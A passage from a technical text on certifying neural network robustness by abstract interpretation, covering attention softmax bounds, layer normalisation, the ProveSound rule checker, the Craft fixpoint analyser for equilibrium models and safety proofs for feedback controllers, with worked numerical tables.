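| first | 2, 1, 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| first two | 2, 2, 1 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| all | 2, 2, 2 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |

The minimum is 1.2. Bounding each weight separately gives [0.2, 0.5] for all three and a lower bound of only 1, because the separate bounds don't require the weights to add up to 1.

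This made a large difference on small image classifiers with attention. The table gives the share of correctly classified MNIST images that each method proved, with the image cut into 16 patches:

| Task | ε | CROWN | With the exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| All ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

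The result in the last row is very low compared with results for ordinary networks. GPUPoly verified about 74% of the correctly classified images on a fully connected MNIST network at nearly the same ε. The reported runs used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, while the soundness theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to the softmax. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, disagrees and proves that the difficulty lies in multiplying queries by keys. One can compute a head's exact worst case over a box in polynomial time if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if the query varies too. The two results are compatible. Replacing a poor softmax bound clearly helps, but even an exact bound uses only the score intervals, which don't capture how the scores depend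 on each other and on the values.

Ataei instead relaxes a head's scores, weights and values together, in a convex optimisation problem that goes beyond linear inequalities. For small perturbations, halving the radius cuts the error of the resulting bound to about a quarter. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the bounds were tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The proofs cover only one head at a time, with perturbations applied directly to that head's inputs.

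### Normalisation, and how far this is from deployed models

Most transformers also normalise each token's vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so every output depends on all the inputs through squares, a square root and a division. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives this as a reason to replace the operation. The best trainable replacement it tested from scratch is built from comparisons and affine steps, but the paper no longer recommends it for large models. Liu and colleagues used networks that subtract the mean without dividing, which makes the step affine and therefore exact in DeepPoly.

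One bound on the full operation holds for any input. Before the learned scaling, the d outputs z_1, …, z_d sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d. For any output z_k, the others sum to −z_k, so their squares sum to at least z_k²/(d − 1). Therefore |z_k| is at most √(d − 1), as *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, this is about 27.7. The bound stops errors from growing without limit from layer to layer, but it is a constant, so it loses the relation to the inputs, like the upper bound for max pooling.

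The complete transformers verified in this work are classifiers with a few layers, and the perturbation is a change to one word's vector or a slight change in pixel values. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, the bounds cover only individual attention heads.

It is also hard to define the property to verify for a chatbot, because it has no fixed set of classes and a user can change the whole prompt. Nobody is close to proving DeepPoly-style guarantees for a deployed language model, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that existing formal verification is not readily applicable to such models. The paper instead computes a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. This bound can show that the model is unsafe on that prompt, but a low value does not show that it is safe.

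### Having a solver check the rules

Shortcuts added for speed need a soundness proof, just as new operations do. ProveSound, the automatic checker from *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, checks both. The designer writes three things in ConstraintFlow: what the analyser stores for each neuron and what those entries mean, a rule for each operation, and the order in which to process the network.

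A rule has to be sound for every network, and no solver can check them all, so ProveSound builds a symbolic network containing only the neurons that appear in the rule, with unknowns for their values and bounds. It then uses a solver to check whether the old bounds can all be correct while the new one is wrong. If the solver proves this impossible, the rule is sound wherever it applies. For the first product bound above, this means checking whether any x in [−1, 2] and y in [1, 3] satisfy x·y < x − y + 1.

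Back-substitution is harder to check because the number of rounds depends on the network. The designer must supply a loop invariant, for example that the current expression never exceeds the neuron it bounds. The solver checks that the invariant holds at the start and that one more replacement preserves it. Classical program analysis also needs invariants for loops, but here the loop is in the analyser, even when the network has none.

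These are the times for DeepPoly's rules:

| Operation | Time to verify the rule |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 s |
| Product of two neurons | 2.1 s |
| Max pooling over at most 10 neurons | 197 s |
| Affine step, layers of at most 2,048 neurons | 890 s |

The proofs hold for any number of layers, but only up to the stated width. The team tested affine rules for layers of up to 8,192 neurons. ProveSound also found errors that the team had randomly inserted into correct rules.

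The verifier can check a whole family of rules at once. For example, one new analyser in the paper leaves the slope of an unstable ReLU's lower bound as an unknown between 0 and 1. The solver proves the rule sound for every slope in that range, so an optimiser can later pick any of them without a new proof.

There are important limits:

- ProveSound checks the mathematics of a rule, so the C or Python code that implements it can still contain mistakes.
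- The solver works with real numbers, so the proofs do not cover rounding.
- A correct rule that uses back-substitution can fail the check if the designer's invariant is too weak.
- The evaluation leaves out sigmoid and tanh, because checking formulas with these functions may be undecidable, which means that no algorithm could settle every case.

The last limit probably applies to softmax too, since it also contains exponentials. ProveSound can check the products in attention, but it can't currently check the LSTM planes, where an automatic check would be especially useful.

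### Recurrent networks and fixpoints

PROVER unrolls an LSTM frame by frame, so it needs no join or widening, but it loses precision as errors accumulate from frame to frame. On MNIST with ε = 0.01 and a 32-unit LSTM, it verified robustness for 91% of the images when each was split into four frames, and 63% with seven frames.

Other networks cannot be written out in advance. A deep equilibrium model repeats one layer until its values stop changing and uses the result, a fixpoint, as its output. The number of rounds depends on the input. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, built an analyser called Craft for a variant that always has exactly one fixpoint. Their small example repeats

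s1 := max(0, 0.5·s1 − 0.1·s2 + 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2)

s2 := max(0, 0.1·s1 + 0.5·s2 − 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2)

and chooses class 1 if s1 − s2 ends up positive. Both assignments use the values from the previous round. For x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.5, the values settle at about 0.123 and 0.085, so the class is 1. The task is to prove the same class when each input may change by 0.05.

A classical loop analysis joins the descriptions from all rounds, including the start at s1 = s2 = 0. Only the final values matter here, so Craft skips the join. It applies the abstract transformer repeatedly until the new description lies inside the previous one. Then no real run that starts in the described set can leave it. Since every run converges to the fixpoint, the fixpoint must also be in the set. Further rounds can then tighten the result.

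One can follow this with intervals, starting from a guess of [0, 0.2] for both variables:

| Round | s1 | s2 | s1 − s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| 1 | [0.04, 0.18] | [0.02, 0.16] | [−0.12, 0.16] |
| 2 | [0.064, 0.168] | [0.034, 0.138] | [−0.074, 0.134] |
| Limit | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.110] | [−0.012, 0.088] |
| True range | [0.104, 0.142] | [0.065, 0.104] | [0.015, 0.062] |

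The inclusion test succeeds in the first round, so the fixpoints lie in these intervals. The proof of class 1 still fails because intervals do not track that s1 and s2 depend on the same inputs. With zonotopes, Craft's method proves the property, but the classical analysis with joins still fails.

So Craft restores the inclusion test but avoids the join and the widening. DeepPoly is unsuitable for this test because its linear bounds describe s1 and s2 in terms of the inputs. To compare two rounds, the analyser would first have to eliminate the inputs, which is coNP-hard. Comparing two zonotopes exactly is also hard (coNP-complete).

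Craft therefore uses a restricted zonotope with as many noise symbols as variables, plus a separate box. Before each inclusion test, it rewrites a zonotope with many symbols in terms of a few fixed directions, adding up absolute coefficients so that the new shape contains the old one. The test then only checks that certain sums of coefficients are at most 1, in time cubic in the number of variables. The test can miss a true inclusion but never accepts a false one. In the experiments, Craft was about 100 times faster than earlier verifiers for these networks and handled networks ten times as large.

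### Controllers in a feedback loop

A network that controls a drone or a heater also runs in a loop, because each action changes the state it reads next. An analyser can write out a fixed number of steps, but proving that the system stays safe forever requires a set of states that it can never leave in one step. Craft's shortcut does not carry over directly, because the proof must cover every intermediate state. A drone, for example, must not crash on the way to its final position.

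Consider a deviation x that a small network corrects by −½·max(0, x) + ½·max(0, −x), while a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1 acts at every step:

x := x − ½·max(0, x) + ½·max(0, −x) + w.

The two ReLUs together subtract half of x, so from [−1, 1] the next state lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. Intervals give [−1.6, 1.6], which is too wide to show that the state stays in [−1, 1]. DeepPoly with its usual lower slope of 0 in a tie gives [−1.1, 1.1], which is still slightly too wide. With a lower slope of ½ it gives [−0.85, 0.85], which lies inside [−1, 1], so a system that starts in [−1, 1] stays there forever. Inclusion is easy to check because the analyser keeps only an interval between steps and uses linear bounds within each step.

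This proof started from the right interval. If the system starts in [−0.1, 0.1] instead, one step with slope ½ gives the larger interval [−0.175, 0.175], so the analyser has to join the two and repeat the step. The upper bound rises to 0.231, then to 0.273, and approaches 0.4 without reaching it. A widening that raises the upper bound to 1 ends the iteration, because the next inclusion test succeeds.
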